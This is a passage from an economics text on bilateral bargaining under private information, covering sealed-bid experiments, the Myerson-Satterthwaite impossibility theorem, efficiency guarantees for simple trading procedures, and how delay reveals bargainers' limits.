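With this many equilibria, the buyer and seller have the same coordination problem as players of the demand game. Suppose the buyer expects a price of 0.4 and the seller expects 0.6. The buyer never bids more than 0.4 and the seller never asks less than 0.6, so they miss every deal, even when the buyer would pay up to 1 and the seller would accept as little as 0.

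Leininger and colleagues considered their results discouraging for anyone hoping to use the procedure in practice, but added that it might still be useful if real bargainers kept to linear strategies.

### What people bid

Early evidence on that point was encouraging. Across eight experiments, Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, found that people captured a large part of the possible gains and bid roughly in line with the linear equilibrium. Rapoport, Daniel and Seale (1998), in *Reinforcement-Based Adaptive Learning in Asymmetric Two-Person Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, ran two further experiments in which one side had better information than the other. Pairs stayed together for 50 rounds, and their bids again roughly followed the linear equilibrium. But partners who meet repeatedly can build a reputation for tough bidding, which single-round theory does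 not cover.

Later experiments avoided this by changing partners at random. In each condition, 20 buyers and 20 sellers bargained for 50 rounds, with buyers' limits drawn evenly from 0 to 200 and sellers' from 0 to 100. There was room for agreement in 762 of the 1,000 bargains. The linear equilibrium predicts a deal in two thirds of such cases. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, report 522 deals under the ordinary rules, or 68.5 percent of those possible.

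The individual bids matched the prediction less well. Sellers exaggerated their limits, but by less than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, a seller asks 50 plus two thirds of the limit. The line that best fits the actual asks is about 35 plus 0.72 times the limit. At a limit of 50, the equilibrium ask is about 83 and the fitted ask is about 71.

The missed deals alone cannot show whether people shade because they have weighed the odds or because they think that bargaining calls for it. One way to find out is to make honesty the best policy. In an earlier experiment, Parco and Rapoport paid each party a bonus of half the difference between the two bids whenever a deal occurred. The buyer's earnings are then

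v − (b + s)/2 + (b − s)/2 = v − s.

The buyer's bid affects whether there is a deal, but not what the buyer earns from one. A buyer who bids v gets every deal in which the seller asks less than v and avoids every deal that would bring a loss, so no other bid can do better. Likewise, a seller can do no better than to ask c.

The bonus raised the number of deals to 604, far short of 762. Perhaps the students had not worked out what the formula implied. Parco and Murphy therefore repeated the experiment with the same limits and pairings, but without mentioning a bonus. In the instructions, they gave players the simplified formula and told them that their own offers would not affect their earnings from a deal. The number of deals rose to 677.

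| | Ordinary rules | Bonus | Bonus with simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, with 762 possible | 522 | 604 | 677 |
| Buyers' bids shaded by more than 5 | 67.9% | 57.3% | 44.9% |
| Sellers' bids shaded by more than 5 | 81.2% | 60.5% | 40.5% |
| Buyers' bids exactly at the limit | 9.7% | 17.0% | 30.9% |
| Sellers' bids exactly at the limit | 2.5% | 10.6% | 22.2% |

The buyers' figures overstate their mistakes. No seller had a limit above 100, so a buyer with a limit of 160 could bid 100 and still expect a deal with any honest seller. Some buyers did this and lost little by it, though it reduced the seller's earnings. Sellers had no similar reason to hide their limits, yet about 40 percent of their asks were more than 5 above their limit.

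The deal counts slightly understate the losses. Three sellers often asked for less than their limit, apparently to encourage buyers to join them in collecting larger bonuses. Some of the 677 deals were therefore made when no price satisfied both sides' limits, so the students missed more than 85 worthwhile deals.

Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have a built-in tendency to misstate their limits when they bargain. But participants may instead have shaded their bids out of habit, since shading is profitable in ordinary bargaining and they had only an hour to learn an unfamiliar rule. This would also fit the data, in which a change of wording removed much of the shading and bids moved closer to the true limits as the rounds went on.

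### Traders who state their limits

Even under the ordinary rules, some people bid their limit. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) call this naive play in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* and test whether it helps or harms the other deals. In their main setting, the seller's limit is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90, all with equal chances. No price suits both sides when the seller's limit is 70 and the buyer's is 30, but every other pairing allows a deal.

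Because each side has just two possible limits, an equilibrium can secure every worthwhile deal. The seller with a limit of 10 and the buyer with a limit of 30 both bid 30, while the seller with a limit of 70 and the buyer with a limit of 90 both bid 70. But the buyer with a limit of 30 gains nothing from a deal at 30, and bids that much only because no lower bid would succeed. If some sellers ask for their true limit of 10, this buyer does better by bidding 10 and trading only with them. In theory, honest traders can therefore destroy the efficient equilibrium by giving others a reason to shade their bids more.

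In the experiment, 272 participants bargained for 40 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions, each participant had a one in four chance of facing a computer that bid its true limit. Possajennikov and Saran used a second setting in which sellers had limits of 5 or 70 and buyers had limits of 30 or 95. In that setting, the efficient equilibrium can leave everyone with a gain, and it still holds if up to 19 percent of traders are naive.

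The participants did not reach the efficient equilibrium in either setting. These are the shares of pairings that traded when everyone faced another person:

| Pairing | Main setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-limit seller, high-limit buyer (surplus 80 or 90) | 85% | 95% |
| High-limit seller, high-limit buyer (surplus 20 or 25) | 55% | 62% |
| Low-limit seller, low-limit buyer (surplus 20 or 25) | 44% | 48% |

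As in the uniform example, most of the missed deals were small. If the three pairings were equally common, these rates would yield about 73 percent of the available surplus in the main setting and 81 percent in the second.

People did not shade their bids more when they might face a computer. In the main setting, matching those bids with each other would have produced deals at almost the same rates of 86, 53 and 44 percent. The total number of deals rose because the computers' honest bids were easy to meet.

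Sellers with low limits and buyers with high limits had the most to gain from shading. They bid their limit only 7 percent of the time and shaded by an average of about 26 points over all rounds. The other traders shaded by about 4 points on average, and between a quarter and a third of their bids in the second half of the experiment were exactly at the limit. This fits the idea that shading grows with the chance of a deal. Possajennikov and Saran suggest that a dislike of lying may also play a part, since it would matter most where a lie brings little. The traders with less to gain were about 10 percentage points more likely to tell the truth when the instructions asked them to report their value or cost instead of a price. No participant bid honestly in every round, and 24 percent never did.

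People adjusted their bids partway towards what would have worked best in earlier rounds, which looks more like learning by trial and error than solving for an equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran explain how such players could still have produced the linear pattern in the older experiments. Suppose that in the uniform example a quarter of buyers treat the seller's ask as a random number between 0 and 1. Their best bid is 2v/3. The other three quarters assume that sellers treat buyers' bids as random in the same way, and their best bid is 2v/3 + 1/9. None of these buyers plays the linear equilibrium, but their average bid is 2v/3 + 1/12, the same as the equilibrium bid.

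## Why no procedure secures every worthwhile deal

A single round of sealed bids misses deals because both sides shade. The parties could try other rules, such as telling a mediator their limits in confidence or bargaining over several rounds. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can secure every worthwhile deal if four conditions hold:

- The limits are private, independent and overlapping. Only its owner knows each limit, and it can fall anywhere in a range. The two ranges overlap, so a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
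- Participation is voluntary. Each party, knowing its own limit, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- The parties play an equilibrium, so neither can gain by acting differently.
- There is no outside money. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem also assumes that each party cares only about its average gain in money.

This result requires sellers' and buyers' ranges to overlap, because otherwise one price may suit everyone. If sellers' limits ran from 0 to 40 and buyers' from 60 to 100, a fixed price of 50 would secure every deal. The result also requires that limits can fall anywhere in their range. Possajennikov and Saran's traders had only two possible limits on each side, which is why an equilibrium could secure every worthwhile deal. If every limit in between is also possible, however unlikely, no procedure can do so.

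### Reducing every procedure to honest reports

The proof has to cover every possible procedure, and the revelation principle makes this feasible. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their limits, work out what parties with those limits would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. A party that could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different limit, which would contradict the equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium too, and it leads to the same deals at the same prices.

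To reproduce the linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid procedure, the mediator would arrange a deal whenever v is at least c + 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. The parties lose nothing by being honest because the mediator shades their bids for them. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which the parties report their limits and honesty is an equilibrium.

### What honesty costs

A buyer with a limit of 70 could pretend it is 69. This buyer would get the same deals as a buyer whose limit really is 69, but would gain 1 more from each. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must leave the buyer with a limit of 70 better off than the buyer with a limit of 69 by at least this extra gain.

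Let U(v) be the average gain of a buyer with limit v, and q(v) the chance that this buyer gets a deal. Comparing neighbouring limits in both directions shows that U rises at the rate q(v), so

U(v) = U(lowest limit) + ∫ q(t) dt,

where the integral runs from the lowest limit up to v. Economists call the integral the buyer's information rent. It means that giving a deal to a buyer with a low limit also raises the gain of every buyer with a higher one.

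Let F(v) be the chance that the buyer's limit is at most v, and f(v) its density. A share 1 − F(v) of buyers have higher limits, so a deal for a buyer with limit v adds (1 − F(v))/f(v) to the average rent. Sellers can exaggerate in the other direction. If G(c) is the chance that the seller's limit is at most c, and g(c) its density, a deal for a seller with limit c adds G(c)/g(c). Subtracting the buyer's rent from v, and adding the seller's rent to c, gives

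virtual value = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

virtual cost = c + G(c)/g(c).

With no outside money, the parties' gains must add up to the surplus from their deals. Taking the rents out of both sides of this equation leaves

U_buyer(lowest limit) + U_seller(highest limit) = E[(virtual value − virtual cost) × trade].

Here E is the average over all pairs of limits, and "trade" is 1 if the buyer and seller make a deal and 0 if they don't. The left side is the combined gain of the buyer and seller in the weakest positions. Neither will take part at a loss, so the right side must be at least 0. Deals whose virtual value exceeds their virtual cost raise the right side, and deals whose virtual value is below their virtual cost lower it.

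Making every worthwhile deal always overdraws the budget. To see why, count the surplus one unit of price at a time. A deal between limits of 50 and 70 is worth 20 because there are 20 units of price between them. The average surplus is therefore the sum, over all prices t, of the chance that the seller's limit is below t and the buyer's is above it, or

∫ G(t) × (1 − F(t)) dt.

If the parties make every worthwhile deal, a buyer with limit t gets a deal with probability G(t). When both limits have the same range, the buyer's average rent is then given by the same integral as the average surplus, and so is the seller's. The two rents therefore add up to twice the surplus that the deals produce.

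The buyer could pay the seller's reported limit and the seller could receive the buyer's, with an outsider paying the difference. For the bicycle, the buyer would pay 50, the seller would receive 70, and the outsider would add 20. Parco and Murphy's bonus made honest reporting the best strategy in this way, with the experimenters supplying the money.

In general, the smallest subsidy that works is the same integral taken only from the buyer's lowest limit to the seller's highest. With buyers' limits between 0 and 200 and sellers' between 0 and 100, as in those experiments, the average surplus is about 58 and the smallest subsidy is about 33. The subsidy is 25 less than the surplus because the outsider can recover 25 by charging the seller an entry fee, which even a seller with a limit of 100 would accept because they would gain that much on average.

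### The budget when limits are spread evenly

When both limits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1 and the virtual cost is 2c. A deal therefore changes the budget by 2v − 1 − 2c, or twice the gap between the limits minus 1, so it adds to the budget only if the gap exceeds 1/2. Half of all pairings allow a worthwhile deal, and the average gap in those pairings is 1/3. Making every worthwhile deal would change the budget by ½ × (2/3 − 1) = −1/6 on average, which requires a subsidy of 1/6, as large as the whole surplus.

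| Gap between the limits | Surplus from these deals | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 0.083 | +0.042 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.057 | −0.042 |
| Below 1/4 | 0.026 | −0.167 |
| All worthwhile deals | 0.167 | −0.167 |

Deals with a larger gap between v and c bring more surplus for each unit of budget they use, so the best procedure gives them priority. Deals with a gap above 1/2 together add 1/24 to the budget, and deals with a gap between 1/4 and 1/2 use up exactly that amount. The best rule is therefore to trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, as in the linear equilibrium. Its expected surplus of 9/64 is the second best, the largest that any voluntary procedure can achieve without outside money.

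Deals worth less than 1/4 account for only 16 percent of the surplus, but including them would require the entire subsidy of 1/6. The subsidy is this large because a buyer with a high limit could pretend to have a lower one to get a better price, and the procedure has to pay every such buyer enough to be truthful.

### What simple procedures guarantee

The second best is 84 percent of the first best in the uniform example, but it can be much lower when limits have other distributions. Deng, Mao and colleagues proved in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) that it never falls below a fixed share of the first best. They showed that a random-proposer procedure, in which a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, always secures at least 1/8.23 of the first best, or about 12 percent.

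Hartline and Wang (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, give a short proof that the random proposer secures at least a quarter. Take a buyer with limit v. Counting by units of price again, the surplus available to this buyer is the sum, over all prices below v, of the share of sellers whose limit is below that price. Let m be the price that half as many sellers would accept as would accept v, and split the sum at m:

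- Between m and v, the buyer can secure at least half of the surplus by offering m. The offer attracts at least half as many sellers as any price up to v would, and brings the buyer v − m from each.
- Below m, the seller can secure at least half. Rank sellers from the lowest limit to the highest, and let each ask for the limit of the seller at twice its rank. A seller at the 10th percentile, for example, would ask for the limit of a seller at the 20th. At any price below m, half of the sellers with lower limits ask for more than that price, so they gain that unit of surplus. The buyer accepts their asks because none of them exceeds v.

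The seller can follow this rule without knowing v. Each party earns at least as much from its best offer as from the offer described here, and each makes the offer half the time, so together they secure at least a quarter of the first best.

Hartline and Wang use a multiple other than 2 to recover the guarantee of 1/3.147, or about 32 percent, that Yumou Fei proved in 2022. Xiaohui Bei, Wenhao Wu and Shengwei Zhou raised the guarantee to 1/e, about 37 percent, in 2026. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) gives distributions for which the random proposer secures only 43.7 percent, so the guarantee cannot reach one half.

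An advantage of the random proposer is that whoever tosses the coin doesn't need to know anything about the limits. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, notes that the random proposer always secures at least half of the second best, while a procedure based on honest reports can't guarantee any fixed share of it without information about the distributions. This doesn't contradict the revelation principle, because the mediator must know what the parties believe about each other to work out what they would have done.

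A fixed price is simpler still. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the buyer's median limit is above the seller's, any price p between the two medians secures at least half of the first best. In the first best, the parties gain the unit of surplus at any t above p whenever the buyer's limit is above t and the seller's is below t. With a fixed price of p, the buyer's condition is the same, but the seller's limit must be below p. At least half of all sellers have limits below p, so the fixed price secures at least half of the units above p. The same argument, with the roles reversed, covers the units below p.

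If the medians are the other way round, fixed prices don't guarantee any particular share of the surplus. Worthwhile deals are then less common, and McAfee argues that the largest share of the surplus tends to be lost to private information when there is little surplus available.

### The best procedure always secures at least half

Until 2026, researchers knew only that, in the worst case, the second best was between 32 and 74 percent of the first best. Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (June 2026) that the second best is always at least half of the first best, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

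The proof replaces the requirement that the budget balance with a weight α on the budget. The task is then to find a trading rule whose surplus, plus α times its budget, is at least half of the first best. Such a rule may run a deficit, but if one exists for every α, a standard duality argument shows that some rule with a balanced budget also secures half.

They build the rule one buyer at a time, starting from the lowest limit. Each buyer first receives the same chances of a deal as the buyer just below. If that isn't enough to meet the target for this buyer, the construction adds deals with the cheapest sellers until it is. In one of their examples, α is 1 and the seller's limit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The first four steps are:

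| Buyer's limit | Chance of a deal if the seller's limit is 0 | Chance of a deal if the seller's limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9/16 | 0 |
| 3 | 31/32 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 11/32 |

Each deal for a buyer with a low limit raises the rents of all buyers with higher limits, so the construction could reach a point where no further deal is worth its rent. Liu and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. They suppose that the construction fails for some list of seller limits and take the shortest such list. They then show that a still shorter list must also fail, which contradicts the choice of the shortest.

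Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter proof in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*. It uses the fact that a party's true limit is an average of virtual ones. In the uniform example, a buyer with limit t has a virtual value of 2t − 1, and the average of this value over all buyers with limits from v to 1 is v. This lets them bound the first best by the average virtual surplus at limits that a random process reaches by starting from the true ones.

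The process tends to move towards buyers with higher limits and sellers with lower ones, so the bound is too generous by some factor. That factor can be arbitrarily large if the buyer's and seller's limits move for independent lengths of time. But the proof can link the two times, so that the seller's limit moves only briefly whenever the buyer's moves for long. The factor then stays below 2, which gives the guarantee of one half.

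To show that nothing better is possible, Liu and colleagues constructed a family of examples in which most buyers have limits near 0 and most sellers have limits near 1. Worthwhile deals are rare, and small ones are much more common than large ones. A few sellers have a limit of exactly 0 and a few buyers a limit of exactly 1. Only deals between these sellers and these buyers add to the budget, and they have to pay for all the others.

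For one choice of the family's parameters, the best procedure makes a deal only if one party has its most favourable limit and the gap is at least about 0.001, and it secures 50.7 percent of the first best. Nearly all of the loss comes from deals worth less than 0.001 each, which are common enough to account for about 46 percent of the first best. Other choices of the parameters bring the best procedure's share arbitrarily close to 50 percent.

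The worst case therefore requires a very uneven distribution of limits. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Zhengyang Liu, Ying Qin and Zihe Wang, 2026) raises the guarantee to 72.5 percent for buyers whose limits have a monotone hazard rate. Under this condition, as the price rises, the buyers still willing to pay it become more likely to drop out at the next small increase. The condition holds for the uniform distribution but not for the buyers in Liu and colleagues' example.

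The loss looks smaller when measured against total welfare, which includes what an unsold item is worth to its seller. Private limits can destroy some of the gain from trade but not this existing value. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, show that the second best always achieves at least 88.8 percent of the first best's total welfare. A seller who values a house at 100 and misses a sale at 110 loses a small part of total welfare but all of the gain from trade.

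Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, proved that the guarantee of one half also holds in markets where many buyers and sellers trade one item each and only some pairs can deal with each other. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues extended the guarantee to several goods, even if a buyer's values for different goods are related, as long as the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods.

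### Subsidies, brokers and wasted payments

The theorem fails if an outsider is willing to pay. Bei and colleagues calculated how much a limited subsidy helps in the worst case:

| Subsidy, as a share of the first best | Guaranteed share of the first best |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1% | 56.6% |
| 10% | about 73.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first small amount of subsidy helps most, but no subsidy smaller than the full first-best gains from trade can guarantee every worthwhile deal. The uniform example requires a subsidy that large.

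An outsider who takes money out has the opposite effect. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a broker who controls the only way to trade and maximises profit. In the uniform example, the broker arranges deals only when the gap is at least 1/2, since smaller deals would cost more in rents than they bring in. The surplus falls to 1/12, half of the first best, and the broker keeps half of this reduced surplus.

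Taking money out of a deal, so that the threat of losing it makes the parties more honest, never helps when their limits are independent and honesty is an equilibrium. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) examines procedures in which the buyer pays more than the seller receives and nobody gets the difference. Under these conditions, any such procedure has a counterpart that makes the same deals, wastes nothing and leaves the traders at least as well off.

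The answer changes under a stricter requirement, dominant-strategy honesty, which means that each party does best by being honest whatever the other reports. Without waste, the only procedures that meet it are fixed prices, which may be chosen at random. Waste allows the buyer's price to differ from the seller's, so a randomised procedure can produce deals for pairs of limits that no single price would suit. For some distributions of limits, this multiplies the traders' gains many times over, but even these procedures do not guarantee any fixed share of the first best.

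### Committing before the limits are known

The theorem assumes voluntary participation, meaning that a party can withdraw after learning its own limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showing that the parties can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money if some of them take part at an expected loss.

In the uniform example, suppose the buyer pays the seller's limit, the seller receives the buyer's limit, and each party pays an entry fee of 1/12. On average, the fees cover the gap between what the seller receives and what the buyer pays. Before learning its limit, each party expects to gain 1/6 from trading, which is more than the fee, so both would sign up. Once they know their limits, a buyer below about 0.41 or a seller above about 0.59 expects to lose and would want to withdraw. Two firms could therefore avoid losing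 worthwhile deals by signing a binding contract before either knows its costs or needs, but a buyer and seller who already know theirs when they meet could not.

### Shared ownership

The theorem also depends on one party owning the whole item. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) cites a 1987 result by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer that trade can be efficient if both parties start with some of a divisible good and either might turn out to be the buyer.

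For example, suppose two partners each own half of a business, and each one's value for the whole is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each bids a price for the whole, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/6. Both partners use the same formula, so the one with the higher value always gets the business. With a separate buyer and seller, sealed bids rise with their limits at the same rate, but a seller bids 1/6 more than a buyer with the same limit, so they miss some worthwhile deals.

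A partner with a low value will probably sell and so bids above that value, while one with a high value will probably buy and so bids below it. A partner with a value of 1/2 is equally likely to buy or sell and bids honestly. Because the temptations to overbid and underbid partly cancel, it takes less money to keep the partners honest. Their rents add up to 1/12, which is less than the surplus of 1/6 from giving the business to whoever values it more. The rents rise as the shares become less equal, but the partners can still secure every worthwhile deal as long as neither owns more than about 79 percent. When one partner owns everything, the rents reach 1/3 and the subsidy of 1/6 is necessary again.

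### When money is worth more to the owner

Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party whether or not it has the item. They assume instead that the item is a normal good, which means people will pay more for it as they become richer.

In the paper's simplest example, a party with money m has a utility of m without the item and (1 + θ)m with it, where each party's θ is private. Suppose the seller has the item and 100 units of money, and the buyer has 300. A lottery gives the item and all 400 units to the seller with probability 1/4 and to the buyer with probability 3/4. The seller's average utility is ¼ × (1 + θ) × 400 = (1 + θ) × 100, the same as without a deal. The buyer's rises from 300 to ¾ × (1 + θ) × 400 = (1 + θ) × 300. Neither party has to report its θ, so neither can gain by lying, and no other arrangement would make both better off.

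This is efficient in a different sense from the one used so far, because the item can end up with the party that values it less. The lottery works because money is worth more to whoever has the item, which creates a second source of gain. This gain doesn't depend on risk aversion, since neither party in the example minds risk. Garratt and Pycia extend the result to a broader class of preferences, including ones in which each extra unit of money matters less. In general, though, their result requires either that private information have only a small effect on preferences or that the range of possible types be narrow.

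### Many traders

Competition reduces the loss. McAfee reports that the loss per trader shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the smaller of the number of buyers and the number of sellers. With many traders, a single report rarely changes the price, so traders gain little by misreporting what a deal is worth to them. A procedure McAfee introduced in 1992 ensures honesty by sometimes cancelling the least valuable deal, which matters little in a large market.

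This works only if the traders can replace one another. If each of a thousand buyers can use the goods of only one seller, the market is really a thousand separate bargains. Bei and colleagues' model allows such markets, so their guarantee stays at one half however many traders take part.

### Related limits

If the limits are correlated, each party can infer something about the other's limit from its own. McAfee describes results, including joint work with Philip Reny, showing that this can make every worthwhile deal possible. The procedure attaches a side bet to each party's report, and the bet is on what the other party will report. For example, if buyers with high limits tend to meet sellers with high limits, a buyer who reports a low limit must also bet on a low report from the seller. The terms are fair for a buyer whose limit really is low, but a buyer with a high limit would expect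 to lose. The bets can therefore remove almost all the rent that the parties would otherwise have to receive to report honestly.

In practice, when the parties' limits are only weakly correlated, the bets must be large to have any effect, and an honest party may lose far more than the item is worth. Whoever designs the bets also has to know exactly how the limits are related.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that when the agents' private limits are correlated, no procedure that makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee any fixed share even of total welfare, with or without wasted payments. A well-chosen fixed price guarantees about 74 percent of total welfare when the limits are independent.

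## How delay reveals limits, and what it costs

Most bargainers can make another offer after a refusal, unlike the parties to a single round of sealed bids, so a refusal may only postpone the deal. Any buyer can say that a price is too high, but one who refuses it and waits gives up part of what the deal would have brought. A buyer with little to gain loses less by waiting, so waiting can make the claim convincing, though it uses up part of the surplus.

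Economists describe the loss from waiting with a discount factor δ, the value now of receiving 1 in the next round. If δ is 0.8, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now. The loss may come from interest, from going without the bicycle for a while, or from the chance that the opportunity disappears.

### Known limits and immediate agreement

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a fixed total. If one rejects a proposal, the other loses the turn and the rejecting player makes the next one, for as many rounds as it takes. Suppose that both limits are known and that both players have the same δ. Let x be the share of the surplus that a proposer gets. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δx now. The first proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps the rest:

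x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

For the bicycle, with limits of 50 and 70 and a δ of 0.8, a seller who makes the first offer gains 11.11 and the buyer gains 8.89, at a price of 61.11. The buyer accepts at once, because the 11.11 they could gain by making their own offer in the next round is worth 8.89 now. As δ approaches 1, the two gains become equal, as in the Nash solution.

The threat of delay determines the price here, though nobody waits. The split depends heavily on the type of cost. Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed amount per round, and in that case the first proposer gets the whole surplus if their cost is lower.

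### Two offers to a buyer with a private limit

Now suppose the buyer's limit v is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both sides know the seller's limit is 0, so there is always a price both can accept. The seller can make two offers, and a gain in the second round is worth 0.8 times the same gain in the first.

Suppose buyers with limits above k accept the first offer. After a refusal, the seller knows that v is somewhere between 0 and k. Asking p₂ then earns p₂ from every remaining buyer whose limit is above p₂, or p₂(k − p₂) in total, which is highest at p₂ = k/2. The buyer with limit k must be indifferent between paying p₁ now and k/2 later:

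k − p₁ = 0.8(k − k/2), so p₁ = 0.6k.

Buyers with higher limits prefer to pay now. Each extra unit of v adds 1 to the gain from buying now but only 0.8 to the gain from buying later. The seller's expected profit from the two offers is

0.6k(1 − k) + 0.8(k/2)² = 0.6k − 0.4k²,

which is highest at k = 0.75. The seller therefore asks 0.45 and then 0.375. Buyers with limits above 0.75 accept at once, those between 0.375 and 0.75 wait, and the rest never buy. A buyer with a limit of 0.7, for example, would gain 0.25 by accepting 0.45. Waiting brings 0.325, which is worth 0.26 now.

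If every buyer bought at once, the expected surplus would be 0.5. Here it is 0.3875. Delay costs 0.042 and missed agreements cost 0.070.

Being able to make a second offer hurts the seller. With a single final offer, the seller would ask 0.5 and earn 0.25 on average, compared with 0.225 from two offers. If the seller opens at 0.5 but can lower the price later, only buyers with limits above 0.83 accept the first offer, because the others wait for the lower price.

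### The Coase conjecture

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something durable, such as land, faces this problem in an extreme form. Ausubel and colleagues describe the uniform example with a seller who can keep making offers forever. In the simplest equilibrium, the seller cuts the price by the same percentage in every round. The opening price, the proportional cut in each round and the share of remaining buyers who accept each offer all equal h/(1 + h), where h is the square root of 1 − δ.

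| Seller's offers | Opening price | Seller's average profit | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Two, δ = 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 77.5% |
| Unlimited, δ = 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.155 | 85% |
| Unlimited, weekly, 10% annual interest | 0.042 | 0.021 | 98% |
| Unlimited, daily, 10% annual interest | 0.016 | 0.008 | 99% |

The Coase conjecture is that as the time between offers shrinks, the opening price falls to the lowest price the seller would ever need to accept, and the delay disappears. The delay falls slowly as offers become more frequent. Half of all possible buyers have accepted after 16 weeks when offers are weekly, and after 6 weeks when they are daily.

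Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, explains why the seller cannot hold out. If the seller still expects a substantial profit from later sales, skipping one price and moving straight to the next brings all of that profit forward by one round. In exchange, the seller gets a slightly lower price from the buyers who would have accepted the skipped offer. When offers are rapid, some rounds have very few such buyers, so skipping is profitable unless there is almost no later profit to bring forward.

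The result is strongest when both sides know that a deal would yield at least some minimum gain. Suppose the bicycle's seller is known to have a limit of 50, and the buyer's limit is 100 with a probability of 90 percent and 70 otherwise. A seller with one final offer would ask 100 and gain 45 on average. If the seller can keep making offers and each round of waiting reduces the gains from a deal by 1 percent, the opening price is only about 71.2. The price falls to 70 by the fifth offer, however quickly the offers come.

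In the uniform example, where the surplus can be arbitrarily small, the conjecture also requires that buyers respond only to the current price and ignore earlier ones. Otherwise, the seller can cut prices very slowly, because buyers would take any faster cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse. Ausubel and Deneckere proved that the seller's profit can then be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.25.

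Delay or high prices can also persist for other reasons. Wolitzky describes models in which the buyer can leave for a worthwhile alternative. The seller then asks the same price it would if it could make only one offer, and buyers who refuse leave immediately, because the seller would never cut the price enough to make staying worthwhile for the weakest buyer. If the private information concerns quality, as with a used car, long delays can persist even when offers come quickly. This happens when the average car is worth less to the buyer than the best car is worth to its owner.

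The outcome also depends on who makes the offers. A buyer who makes all of them offers the seller's known limit and gets the item at once. When the two take turns, under the assumptions of the conjecture, the buyer never makes a serious offer, because it would reveal a high limit and the seller could then claim about half of the surplus. Ausubel and colleagues compare this strategy with using the right to remain silent.

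### Waiting as a signal

The conjecture made strikes and other long disputes harder for economists to explain. Gul and Sonnenschein (1988), in *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, showed that, under the usual assumptions, screening buyers by their willingness to wait causes delay only if the time between offers is significant. Yet nothing seems to stop a union and a firm from exchanging offers every hour.

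Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let the parties choose how long to wait before replying. In the bicycle example, the seller's limit is now 50, the buyer's is either 70 or 100, and the minimum time between offers is negligible. If the seller thinks a limit of 100 is likely enough, the seller asks for 75, halfway between 50 and 100. A buyer with a limit of 100 accepts. A buyer with a limit of 70 waits, then offers 60, halfway between 50 and 70.

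The silence must last long enough that a buyer with a limit of 100 would not copy it, however quickly the two sides can make offers. That buyer gains 25 by accepting 75 and would gain 40 by paying 60, so the wait must reduce the value of a deal to 25/40, or 62.5 percent, of what it would be without delay. A buyer with a limit of 70 is willing to wait this long because paying 75 would exceed its limit.

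The wait can be long. At 10 percent annual interest, a deal would take 4.7 years to lose 37.5 percent of its value. Silence can therefore work as a signal in a realistic time only if waiting costs much more than interest, as when a strike stops production.

The buyer must also be committed to the delay. Once the buyer chooses the longer silence, the seller can infer that the buyer's limit is 70, and both would then do better to settle at 60 immediately. The signal works only because the buyer cannot receive another offer until the chosen time has passed. If the parties could reopen talks sooner, a buyer with a limit of 100 would choose the longer silence too.

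### When both limits are private

Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* extends the idea to a buyer and seller who both have private limits. At first neither makes an offer. Parties with the most to gain from a deal lose the most by waiting, so they make offers sooner. The longer neither party makes an offer, the more pessimistic each becomes about the other's limit. The first serious offer reveals the limit of whoever makes it. The other party then either accepts or waits again before making a counteroffer, which ends the bargaining.

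Suppose a seller reveals a limit of 50 by asking 70, and the minimum time between offers is again negligible. Buyers with limits of 90 or more accept, since 70 gives them at least half of the surplus. A buyer with a limit of 70 has a surplus of 20 to share, half as much as a buyer with a limit of 90, and so waits until a deal has lost half its value and then offers 60. A buyer with a limit of 60 waits until a deal has lost three quarters of its value and then offers 55.

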